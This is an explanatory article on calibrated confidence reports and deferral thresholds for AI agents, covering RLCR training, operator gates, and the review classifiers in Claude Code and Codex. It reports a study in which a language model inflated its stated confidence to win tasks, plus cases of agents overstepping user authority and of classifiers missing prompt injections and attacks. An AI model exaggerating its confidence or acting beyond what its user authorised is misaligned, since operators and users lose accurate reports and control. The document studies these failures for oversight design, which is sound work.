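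Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the squared penalty with an ordinary reward for right answers. Their method is called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (r − y)².

Damani and colleagues prove that this reward favours both the answer most likely to be right and an honest report of its chances. With an honest report, the expected reward is q², where q is the probability that the answer is right, so choosing an answer more likely to be right always raises it. A model that gave answers it knew to be wrong and reported a confidence of 0 would always report accurately, but it would earn less than one that tried to answer correctly.

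Not every proper scoring rule works this way. If a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, replaces the squared one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average, even if the model reports its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so training would favour the wrong answer.

### How well RLCR's reports work

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that came with several paragraphs of text. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model had to notice when it lacked evidence. The model reasoned, gave an answer, analysed its uncertainty and then reported a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers compared these reports with other confidence measures on similar questions and on six other datasets.

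| Source of the confidence figure | Gap, training task | AUROC, training task | Gap, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report before this training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Report after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Report after RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

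After ordinary training, which rewarded only right answers, the model's confidence reports were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so recalibrating them would have given nearly the same figure for every case. RLCR made the reports informative with only slightly lower accuracy on the training task (62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training).

The separate classifier was another model of the same size, trained to predict whether the ordinarily trained model's answers were right. It did almost as well as RLCR on the training task, but less well on other tasks. A separate scorer is therefore not always better than a self-report. However, this comparison covers only one small model and classifiers trained on a single task.

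On the training task, token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's confidence reports did, but the probabilities were far too high. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the model settling on an answer while it reasons and then writing it with high probability, whether or not the reasoning was sound. On other tasks, RLCR's reports ranked answers better than token probabilities did.

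RLCR's average gap rose from 0.03 on the training task to 0.21 on the others, so an operator who relied on the first figure would set a poor threshold for other kinds of work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says RLCR gives the right incentive for calibration but does not guarantee it, and recommends checking the result on held-out data. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes a later method that keeps the squared penalty and also uses confidence the model states during its reasoning. An operator would still have to check the model's confidence reports on their own cases.

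### Reporting confidence or following a target

RLCR with an external gate is an alternative to RLEC, which trains the model to follow a confidence target in its prompt. The two rewards are closely related. Suppose a gate with threshold t gives 1 − t points for a right answer that passes, −t for a wrong one, and 0 for a deferred case. If the model reports r, its answer passes at every threshold up to r. Adding up the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

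∫₀ʳ (y − t) dt = ry − r²/2.

He and colleagues prove that RLCR's reward is exactly twice this amount. RLCR therefore trains a model for an operator whose threshold is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, while RLEC trains it for one stated threshold at a time.

He and colleagues compared the methods at ten targets from 0 to 0.9, using the same points system. For RLCR, an external rule released the answer if the reported confidence was at or above the target. The scores below are average points per question, so higher is better.

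| Model size | Method | All questions pooled | Eight benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | RLEC | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| 30 billion parameters | RLCR with a gate | 0.236 | 0.146 |
| 4 billion parameters | RLEC | 0.214 | 0.153 |
| 4 billion parameters | RLCR with a gate | 0.235 | 0.173 |

RLEC did better with the larger model and RLCR with the smaller one, but each method had only one training run per size, so this is weak evidence that either is better in general. At 30 billion parameters, each method led on four of the eight benchmarks. RLEC's overall advantage there came mainly from two sets of questions about obscure facts, on which the confidence reports from the RLCR-trained model were much too high.

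The gate in this comparison used raw reports. Recalibration could have made a large difference on those obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the larger RLCR model answered 8.9% of the questions correctly and scored −0.311, while RLEC scored −0.132. Suppose an operator had recalibrated RLCR on a sample of similar questions, and its reports had turned out to contain no useful ranking at all. The gate would have assigned every answer a confidence of about 0.09 and deferred it at every target except 0, for a score of about 0.01. That beats both methods. (An operator who tested RLEC on the same sample could also decide to send all such questions to people, but would need a separate rule to do it.)

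Raw reports can also be too low. The smaller RLCR model got 93% of the school mathematics questions right, but the published figures imply that it never reported a confidence of 0.9 or more on them. A gate with a target of 0.9 would have deferred all the questions. If the reports had been recalibrated on such questions, most of the answers would probably have passed.

But recalibration can't make coarse reports finer. All the confidence values from the RLCR model that He and colleagues examined had just one decimal place, although the prompt allowed more. Thresholds of 0.81 and 0.90 therefore had the same effect on its raw reports. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), Dai and Wang found that reports from several families of models also clustered around a few round numbers on a scale of 0 to 100.

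An operator who can handle a few more reviews may have to send either every case reported at 0.9 confidence or none of them. RLEC responded to differences of 0.01 in its target and could reach lower coverage than RLCR. Their error rates were similar at coverage levels both could reach. The choice therefore depends partly on whether the operator needs fine control more than a confidence figure that can be checked and corrected.

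### Asking before disclosing the threshold

A gate can work without the acting model knowing the threshold, and there is some evidence against telling it. Kumaran and colleagues compared GPT-4o's token-based confidence on the plain questions with its confidence after the prompt had stated a threshold and offered the option to defer. The earlier confidence and the threshold mattered about equally to whether the model abstained. The later confidence had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, while the threshold's correlation was only 0.11, so the later confidence already reflected the decision to answer or defer.

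If a gate compared this later figure with the threshold, the threshold would affect the result twice, once in the model and once in the gate. The recalibration table would also stop working whenever the operator changed the threshold, because the reports would change.

The experiment measured token probabilities, which explains part of the effect. The deferral option and the answers shared the same total probability, so a model that assigned more to deferring necessarily assigned less to its answers. A confidence report in words might change less. Still, asking for the report in a prompt that doesn't mention the threshold avoids the problem and takes almost no extra effort.

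A bigger worry is that a model that knows the threshold will report just enough confidence to pass. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, studied the related case of an agent that gains from getting the task. A user can do a task herself at a cost e, or pay the agent a smaller fee c and risk failure. If success is worth v, she should delegate when the probability of success is above

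1 − (e − c)/v.

This is the same cost rule, where e − c is the extra cost of involving a person and v is the cost of an error. The agent earns the fee whether or not it succeeds, but failures can damage its reputation and lose it future work.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure. An agent could then exaggerate its confidence without looking dishonest.

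They also put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true probability of success, so a poor estimate could not explain any exaggeration. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It also exaggerated on real tasks, where it had to estimate its own chances. The incentive to be chosen made its reports less well calibrated and less informative.

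Recalibration can reveal such exaggeration but can't undo all the damage. Suppose 100 tasks each have a 90% chance of success and another 100 each have a 40% chance. If the model reports high confidence on all the easy tasks and 56 of the hard ones, about 72% of those 156 tasks will succeed. An operator with a threshold of 0.75 would correctly find even the high-confidence reports too unreliable and defer all 200 tasks. With honest reports, the gate could have released the 100 easy ones.

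Arghal and colleagues estimate that the model's reporting eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation in their game. Missing information caused 71% of that loss, and even a user who fully understood how the model reports could not recover that information.

The experiment tests how an agent behaves when it is rewarded for being chosen. It does not show that a model exaggerates its confidence merely because it knows the threshold. But an operator could create a similar incentive by fine-tuning an agent to complete as many tasks as possible without review, since reporting low confidence would then count against it.

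In the game, a rejected task never reaches the agent, which gives the agent another reason to report low confidence: it can avoid a failure that would hurt its reputation. A gate removes this incentive if it stores the agent's proposal for every case, because the reviewer's decision then shows whether the deferred proposal was right.

### When both the model and the gate can defer

A gate can only judge the proposals it receives. If the model may also escalate a case by itself, its own threshold applies first.

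In the 1,000 cases from the first section, with accurate confidence estimates, the model escalates everything below 0.75, so it sends 200 cases to a person and 800 proposals to the gate. Every proposal has a confidence of at least 0.90, so a gate with a threshold of 0.60 lets them all through and has no effect.

An operator who set the gate's threshold at 0.60 because one error is as bad as 2.5 reviews would expect 50 reviews and 80 errors, equivalent to 250 reviews in total. Instead, the operator gets 200 reviews and 35 errors, equivalent to 287.5 reviews. Lowering the threshold would change nothing, but raising it to 0.95 would make the gate defer the 300 cases at 0.90 as well. With both layers in place, the operator can make the agent more cautious than its training did, but not less cautious.

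The stricter layer determines which cases are deferred only when both layers rank cases in the same order, and often they won't. If each layer defers 20% of cases on its own, the two together defer 20% if they pick the same cases and 40% if they pick entirely different ones. An operator who tests each layer separately can therefore badly underestimate the reviewers' workload.

To regain control, the operator can require a proposal and a confidence report for every case. The model may flag cases it would prefer to escalate, but it must still submit a proposal. In the example, the gate then applies its threshold of 0.60 to all 1,000 cases, as intended. The operator also gets a record of how good the model's proposals are in doubtful cases, which it lacks when the model escalates those cases without an answer.

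Such proposals can be right more often than the escalations suggest. Kumaran and colleagues' results for GPT-4o imply that it would have correctly answered about 60% of the 566 questions on which it abstained, compared with 69% of those it chose to answer. This assumes that it did about as well on the questions it chose to answer when it had to answer everything. If an error costs an operator twice as much as a review, acting on all 566 answers would be cheaper than reviewing them all.

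The requirement works only if the model complies. A model strongly disposed to escalate may submit an empty proposal or one that only asks for a person. The operator should count these proposals separately to measure how much of the caseload the gate's threshold doesn't control.

### When the model's escalation should stand

Some reasons to escalate have little to do with whether the proposal is right. A customer may have asked to speak to a person, the request may exceed the agent's authority, or a message may contain instructions that look like an attempt to manipulate the agent. The model can report 97% confidence that company policy calls for a refund and still be right to stop. The gate should let these escalations through regardless of confidence.

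If every escalation went straight to a person, though, the model's trained-in threshold would take effect again. The operator can prevent this by asking the model to choose its reason for escalating from a fixed list. Cases with reasons such as missing authority go straight to a person. When the model is only uncertain, it sends the gate a proposed decision and a confidence report.

Even when a model flags a question only because it is uncertain, the flag may contain information that its confidence report lacks. Ackerman compared the two in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), using a game in which models could answer questions or delegate them. In most cases, how widely a model spread its probability over the possible answers was more closely related to its choices in the game than to its reported confidence. The reports were more closely related to superficial signs of difficulty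 in the question.

Kumaran and colleagues found less reason to trust the model's choice to abstain. They searched Gemma 3 27B for information about whether an answer was right beyond what token probabilities and the verbal report captured, and the little they found did not help predict when the model abstained. An operator who has both measures may therefore lose little by overriding the model's choice to abstain. That choice is more useful to an operator who has only the report.

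The flag is also easy to influence. *Nudgeability* (2026) found that confident wording made models more likely to answer a question and doubtful wording made them more likely to delegate it, with differences of more than 60 percentage points in some cases. The questions on which their behaviour changed had little to do with which ones they could answer unaided. The gate should therefore never pass a case only because the model didn't flag it.

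An operator can test whether the flag helps predict correctness by adding it to the recalibration table. Suppose proposals with a reported confidence of 0.95 are right 93% of the time without a flag and 70% of the time with one. At a threshold of 0.85, the gate should release the first group and defer the second. If both groups are right equally often, the flag adds no information about correctness beyond the reported confidence, and the gate can ignore it in cases of plain uncertainty.

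## What operators of current agents can set

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's computer or in the cloud. Both can have a second model review the agent's riskier actions before they run. The operator is typically a company whose engineers use the agent. The company's administrators can impose some settings on everyone and let each engineer choose the rest.

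Most of the documented controls are either prose instructions or rules about kinds of action. The only numbers in them are counts of the second model's refusals, and none of the controls sets a numeric threshold on the agent's uncertainty. The table draws on Anthropic's *Permission modes* as of November 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June and OpenAI's *Auto-review* as of May.

| Agent | Control | Type | Can the operator see and change it? |
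|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission mode | Kinds of action | Yes |
| Claude Code | Allow, ask and deny rules | Kinds of action | Yes |
| Claude Code | Rules for the second model | Prose instructions | Yes |
| Claude Code | How readily the second model blocks | Its training and Anthropic's fixed instructions | There is no number to see; the operator can only pick another model |
| Claude Code | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session bring in a person | Count of refusals | Visible, but fixed |
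| Codex | Sandbox mode and approval policy | Kinds of action | Yes |
| Codex | Policy for the second model | Prose instructions | Yes |
| Codex | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, stop the agent's turn | Count of refusals | Visible in the published code |

### Rules about kinds of action

Claude Code's permission mode sets which actions go ahead without approval. In Manual mode, a person approves most edits, commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead. Operators can also add rules for particular commands. In auto mode, an allow rule lets a narrowly defined command run without review, a deny rule blocks a command, and an ask rule sends it to a person before the classifier reviews it.

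In terms of the cost rule, an allow rule is a threshold of 0 for one kind of action, and an ask rule is a threshold above 1. A company can use an ask rule to have a person approve every upload of code to a shared repository, but it can't limit the rule to doubtful uploads.

Codex has a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach, and an approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask a person. According to OpenAI, Codex works freely inside the sandbox under the "on-request" policy and asks before going beyond it. A stricter policy makes it ask before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "never", it doesn't ask at all, though any sandbox limits still apply. Administrators can restrict these choices. OpenAI requires its own staff to keep Codex inside the sandbox, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*.

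OpenAI and Anthropic start from different defaults. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its page on permissions, recommended that people approve requests themselves for most tasks, and users of the desktop app had to enable the other modes first. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and by November the default covered interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode, and operators who had set a default kept it. For operators who had never set one, the classifier took over review from their engineers.

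### Instructions to the second model

An operator can write plain-prose instructions for Claude Code's classifier on what to trust and what to block. As of October 2026, Anthropic provided four lists for these instructions. The first describes the operator's environment, such as its own code repositories, so that the classifier doesn't treat an upload there as a leak. The second covers actions that are always blocked, the third covers blocked actions that a user's explicit request can unblock, and the fourth covers exceptions. A command prints the rules in force.

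These lists are prompt instructions to the gate, with the same weakness as a threshold in the acting model's prompt. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which applies before the classifier sees anything. An engineer can add entries to the lists but can't remove the ones an administrator has imposed. (An engineer's exception can still outweigh one of the company's ordinary block rules, though not an unconditional one.)

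A project's instruction file reaches both the agent and the classifier, so a sentence such as "never force push" steers both. The classifier also respects limits that a user states in conversation. But it rereads them from the transcript each time, so it can lose one when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

Codex's reviewer model also follows a written policy, which OpenAI publishes in full. A company can replace the section about its own circumstances, and this text overrides any written by an individual engineer. The reviewer assesses how risky each request is. Low-risk and medium-risk requests can proceed if the policy allows them, and high-risk requests also need enough authorisation from the user. The reviewer denies requests with critical risk.

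### Who holds the classifier's threshold

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, decides whether to block the acting model's actions. Anthropic trains both models, so separating the gate from the acting model does not necessarily put the operator in charge of the cut-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. The classifier first decided quickly whether to block an action, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it chose to block, it considered the same material again, reasoning at length, and made the final decision.

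The classifier's threshold was implicit in its training and in instructions that were the same for every customer, and neither stage compared a score with a stored number. In Anthropic's tests, changing only the last instruction moved the threshold a long way. The tests measured needless blocks on 10,000 real actions, and misses on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

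| Stages used | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, adding the second stage avoids about 809 needless blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. That is worthwhile if a missed dangerous action does less harm than about 780 needless blocks. If 100 in 10,000 were dangerous, that limit would fall to about 77. After a needless block, the agent usually only has to try again, so Anthropic's choice may suit most customers. A company whose agents work close to a production database could reasonably prefer the stricter cut-off, but Anthropic documents no setting that would restore it.

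Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. That judgement depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless block, and Anthropic made it for every operator.

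Operators can replace the classifier's model through a setting that Anthropic documented in November. The default model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and Claude Sonnet 5 by November. A different model could make the classifier stricter or more lenient. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers do the reviewing instead and their verdicts apply, unless the operator opts out.

Codex's operators can read and rewrite more of the policy, but the reviewer model still classifies actions as medium or high risk. Neither company documents a confidence score that an operator could use to test a stricter cut-off.

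Both gates assess how much harm an action could do and whether the user authorised it, rather than how likely it is to be right. An agent that confidently writes faulty code in its own workspace will usually not trigger a review. In a snapshot of Codex's use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and went unreviewed, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

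A refusal usually doesn't reach a person either. In the same snapshot, Codex found a safer route after 4 of the 7 refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Claude Code likewise returns a refusal to the agent, and brings in a person after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, a session would need about 5,000 actions to reach 20 mistaken blocks. In practice these mistakes cluster, because the classifier often lacks the same piece of information each time.

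An operator can build a numeric threshold in Claude Code using hooks, which are the operator's own programs that run before an action. A hook can make Claude Code prompt a person even in auto mode, so it could apply the operator's threshold to a score from a decision model. The operator would have to supply and test that model.

### What the developers have published about errors

The published figures cover several kinds of dangerous action.

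| Gate and date | Test cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety organisation | 7% |

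These rates can't be used to rank the two products, because the cases differ. Even for overeager actions, one figure comes from real incidents and the other from invented ones. The 17% is also imprecise, since it is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 0.7% for Codex covers only attacks that tried to run an attacker's code or to steal or upload data. With deletions and tampering included, the miss rate was 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

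Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved, so it rarely blocks requests that users would allow. But a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, so the figure has to be read alongside the miss rates.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with much worse results, in which Claude Code was given deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that overstepped the user's authority, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. Some actions, such as edits to project files, skip the classifier, which partly explains the result, but the classifier also missed 70% of the overstepping actions it did check. The summary is second-hand, and another Claude model did the initial judging, with people checking its verdicts. Still, the result suggests that an operator whose engineers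 give vague instructions shouldn't rely on the developers' figures.

The rates also change as developers revise their gates. Apollo Research showed Anthropic some of its successful attacks, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects. The miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Operators benefited from this revision but had little say in it, and they would have had just as little say in one that made the classifier more lenient.

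Another test gives more evidence about the acting models than about the gate. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models in July 2026. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks switched off, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review cut the success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%. The attackers had developed their methods against an older Claude model, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

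### Whether people review any better

Anthropic justified the new default by comparing the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that the testers refused the command 13.6% of the time and that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Adding the testers' review to the classifier's would have stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Under the cost rule, a reviewer who misses nearly everything the classifier misses is hardly worth adding. But the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so engineers protecting their own systems may be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

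The testers also became less attentive. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An operator who responds to a risk by sending people many more cases may therefore get worse decisions on each. Asking fewer, larger questions might work better. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often than single commands do.

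### How often agents stop to ask

An agent can also stop without a gate, because its training or instructions lead it to ask. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, an independent site, the ratio was more than two to one on complex tasks.

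The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9% according to jc-aiwiki. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. Some of the change may reflect the product's settings, since Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, Anthropic's text reposted by The Greek Courier).

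The ratio shows that Claude's own disposition to ask produced a large share of the stops, but not that Claude asked at the right moments. For example, asking which of two designs the user prefers counts as a stop even though it doesn't warn of a risky action.

The study also predates auto mode, which changes how readily Claude asks questions as well as when it needs approval. As of November 2026, Anthropic states that auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions". An operator who turns it on to avoid approval prompts will probably get fewer questions too. Claude still asks questions when its instructions explicitly rely on them, so an operator can write the questions it needs into the prompt and test that Claude asks them.

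## Should the operator choose the threshold?

The case for letting operators choose the threshold depends on four premises: (1) the losses at stake differ between deployments, (2) the operator knows its own losses better than the developer does, (3) changing the threshold has the effect the operator intends, and (4) the operator takes account of the people who bear the errors. The first premise is easy to defend, but the fourth is difficult.

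### Costs differ between deployments

Suppose a shop and a hospital both use the agent from the first section, each with the same 1,000 cases. An error costs the shop as much as 4 reviews and the hospital as much as 20, so the shop does best with a threshold of 0.75 and the hospital with 0.95. If the developer trains the agent to use 0.75 for both, the hospital pays 50% more than it needs to. If the developer trains it to use 0.95, the shop pays 53% more. A compromise, in which the agent decides a random half of the 300 cases at confidence 0.90 and hands the rest to a person, would cost each of them about a quarter more than necessary.

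The loss from sharing a threshold depends on the caseload. If the agent had no cases with a confidence between 0.75 and 0.95, the shop and the hospital could use the same threshold without any loss.

In medicine, the right threshold can vary even within one kind of decision. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) explains that a threshold of one half makes sense when both kinds of treatment error do equal harm and the prediction model is sound. Recommendations on colorectal cancer screening, however, imply a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75. Expert panels write these recommendations, and clinics only apply them. So one threshold can't suit everyone when the harm from errors differs, but this doesn't show that each operator should choose its own.

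### What the operator knows

A developer that sells the same agent to shops and hospitals can't know what a wrong refund costs a particular shop. The shop may not know either, because many operators have never estimated what their errors cost, and many have no record of past cases with known right answers.

A rough estimate of how many reviews an error is worth can be enough to set a good threshold. In the example, the hospital would choose the right 500 cases to automate with any estimate from just above 10 reviews per error up to 100, and the shop would choose correctly with any estimate between about 3.4 and 10. If confidence were spread more evenly, any wrong estimate would misplace some cases, but a modestly wrong estimate would misplace only those near the right threshold, where acting and deferring are almost equally good. An operator that knows the order of magnitude can therefore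 choose better than a developer that has to guess for everyone.

Missing labels are a bigger problem. Certifying an error rate of 1% takes hundreds of labelled cases even if the agent makes no mistakes. *ThinkJev* (2026) gives a figure of about 300 groups of decisions. A shop with 40 refunds a month would need more than seven months to collect that many cases, and longer if the gate deferred some of them.

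*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on clinical audits, using 750 labelled cases. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and cases with confidence below a threshold counted as going to a clinician. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the cases and checked them on the other half. Of the thresholds that only just met the reliability target on the first half, 46% passed a statistical check on the second. With a safety margin of five percentage points, 95% passed. An operator with a few dozen labelled cases could not have run this check.

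Such an operator has good reason to start from a default the developer has tested. The developer doesn't have to lock that default, and the operator can replace it once its reviewers have built up a record.

### Whether a new threshold has the intended effect

Suppose an error costs an operator 8 times as much as a review, so the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.875. The agent handles the 300 cases at confidence 0.90, and the operator expects a total cost equal to 480 reviews. If the operator's cases are harder than the ones used for calibration, and the agent gets only 80% of those 300 right, the actual total is 720. Deferring all 300 would have brought the total to 540, so the operator chose the wrong threshold even though it knew its costs exactly.

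Even without such a change in the cases, a threshold can have surprising effects. Chatrath and colleagues set a reliability target of 76% across both the verdicts the system accepted and those it sent to clinicians. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet the target, clinicians had to review 39.2% of the cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5, whose stated confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a clinician. With Qwen 3.7 Plus, the nearest usable threshold gave a reliability of about 87%, well above the target, but required clinicians to review 62% of the cases.

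An operator can find all this out by testing, often on saved records. But Chatrath and colleagues point out that the operator has to run the agent again when the model, the tools or the mix of cases changes.

The same problems affect a threshold the developer chooses. The developer's test cases usually resemble the operator's cases less than the operator's own records do, and the developer may never see the local errors. An operator who does see them has no number to correct if the threshold is in the weights. The threshold should therefore be tested locally because it might fit badly, and this favours letting the operator choose it if the operator does the testing.

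### The people who bear the errors

An operator pays its reviewers every month, but a wrongly refused loan applicant may never complain. The operator can therefore save money by lowering the threshold even when the total harm rises. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, make this objection as part of a framework for judging deployed language-model systems. They score a deployment by its net value,

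U − λ(C_infer + C_retry + C_review + Σ p_k·L_k),

where U is the value of correctly completed requests and the C terms are the costs of computing, retries and reviews. For each kind of failure k, p_k is its probability and L_k the damage it does. The factor λ converts costs into the units of U.

Abbas and colleagues argue that L_k should include the damage to everyone a failure affects, and that operators have an interest in keeping estimates of it low because this makes more deployments look acceptable. They also argue that some harms should have no price. For a severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive data, they set a hard limit instead, p_k ≤ ε_k, which no amount of net value can justify exceeding. They say the limit should hold for every affected group and for all requests, including those that bring in little money.

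If at most 1% of all requests were allowed to end in an unreviewed error, the limit for the 1,000 cases would be 10 errors. The threshold of 0.75 lets through 35, so the shop would have to use 0.95, which lets through 5, whatever its own costs.

An operator can also be too cautious if it counts only its own losses. When a shop refunds 100 euros by mistake, it loses 100 euros, but the customer gains them. Abbas and colleagues would count only the net damage, such as the time it takes to correct the mistake. By that measure, a shop that counts the whole 100 euros sets its threshold too high and makes honest customers wait for a reviewer.

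This objection refutes the fourth premise as a general claim, but it doesn't show that the developer should choose instead. Developers have commercial interests too, since an agent that finishes more work alone is easier to sell. Abbas and colleagues look instead to sector regulators, independent auditors and the communities that bear the risk. At a minimum, they want operators to publish and justify their parameters so that others can contest them. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments on whether publishing the parameters changes what operators do.

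### The same question about scientists

Philosophers of science argued over a similar division of labour decades before language models existed. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that it is probable enough. How probable it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements when they do science, because their job includes accepting hypotheses.

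In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that acceptance requires a value judgement but drew the opposite conclusion, that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician wants to give it to children and a veterinarian wants to give it to monkeys. Suppose tests show a 0.98 probability that the batch is safe. If using a bad batch is 20 times as bad as discarding a good one for monkeys, and 1,000 times as bad for children, the cost rule gives thresholds of 0.95 and 0.999. The veterinarian should then use the vaccine and the physician shouldn't, so a scientist who just declares the batch safe or unsafe gets one of the two decisions wrong.

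Jeffrey argued that adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is wrong for everyone with a less demanding use. He suggested that the scientist either report the probability and let each user decide, or make a separate decision for each use. A developer that trains one threshold into a model resembles the scientist who declares the batch safe. A model that reports its confidence to an operator's gate corresponds to Jeffrey's first suggestion, and a model that applies a threshold stated in its prompt corresponds to the second.

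Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should only report probabilities. He replied that a scientist who states that a hypothesis has probability p is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that accepting that hypothesis is no more a scientist's job than accepting any other, though he considered this one of the most serious objections to his view.

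Rudner's reply applies best to the people who release a language model. A model can output 0.90 without anyone deciding that 0.90 is correct, but someone has to decide that its reports are accurate enough to sell or use. An average gap of 2 percentage points may be acceptable for refunds but too large for drug doses. Sullivan's *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* argues similarly that the risk of harmful error raises the standard for checking a model against the world.

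*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives a more practical answer to Jeffrey. Scientists risk error long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. In animal studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, for example, a stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. People who read only the result don't see that choice, so they can't weigh it. If all value judgments are left to the people who use the science, nobody makes some of them, or scientists make them without admitting it.

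Machine learning has many such choices. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that people who look for values only in a program's data and in the decisions made with it overlook the design choices in between. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, finds some arguments for this conclusion too quick but agrees that building a working system involves value judgements. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the point to test scores. If researchers wrongly conclude from poor scores that life outcomes can't be predicted well, governments may pass up useful policies, while the opposite mistake may lead governments to rely on bad ones. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) suggests that the ideal of value-free science has lost ground among philosophers since 2000, though some still defend Jeffrey.

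For a model that only reports its confidence, the most important choices are about what counts as a correct answer. Suppose ten people rate each comment in the training data, and the developer labels a comment toxic if at least five of them find it toxic. A comment that four of them find toxic is then labeled harmless. A perfectly calibrated model will report high confidence that such comments are harmless, and an operator who sees only that number won't know why. Chatrath and colleagues faced a similar choice in their clinical audits. They counted a verdict as a success if it was correct, and separately tested a stricter definition that also required a sound investigation.

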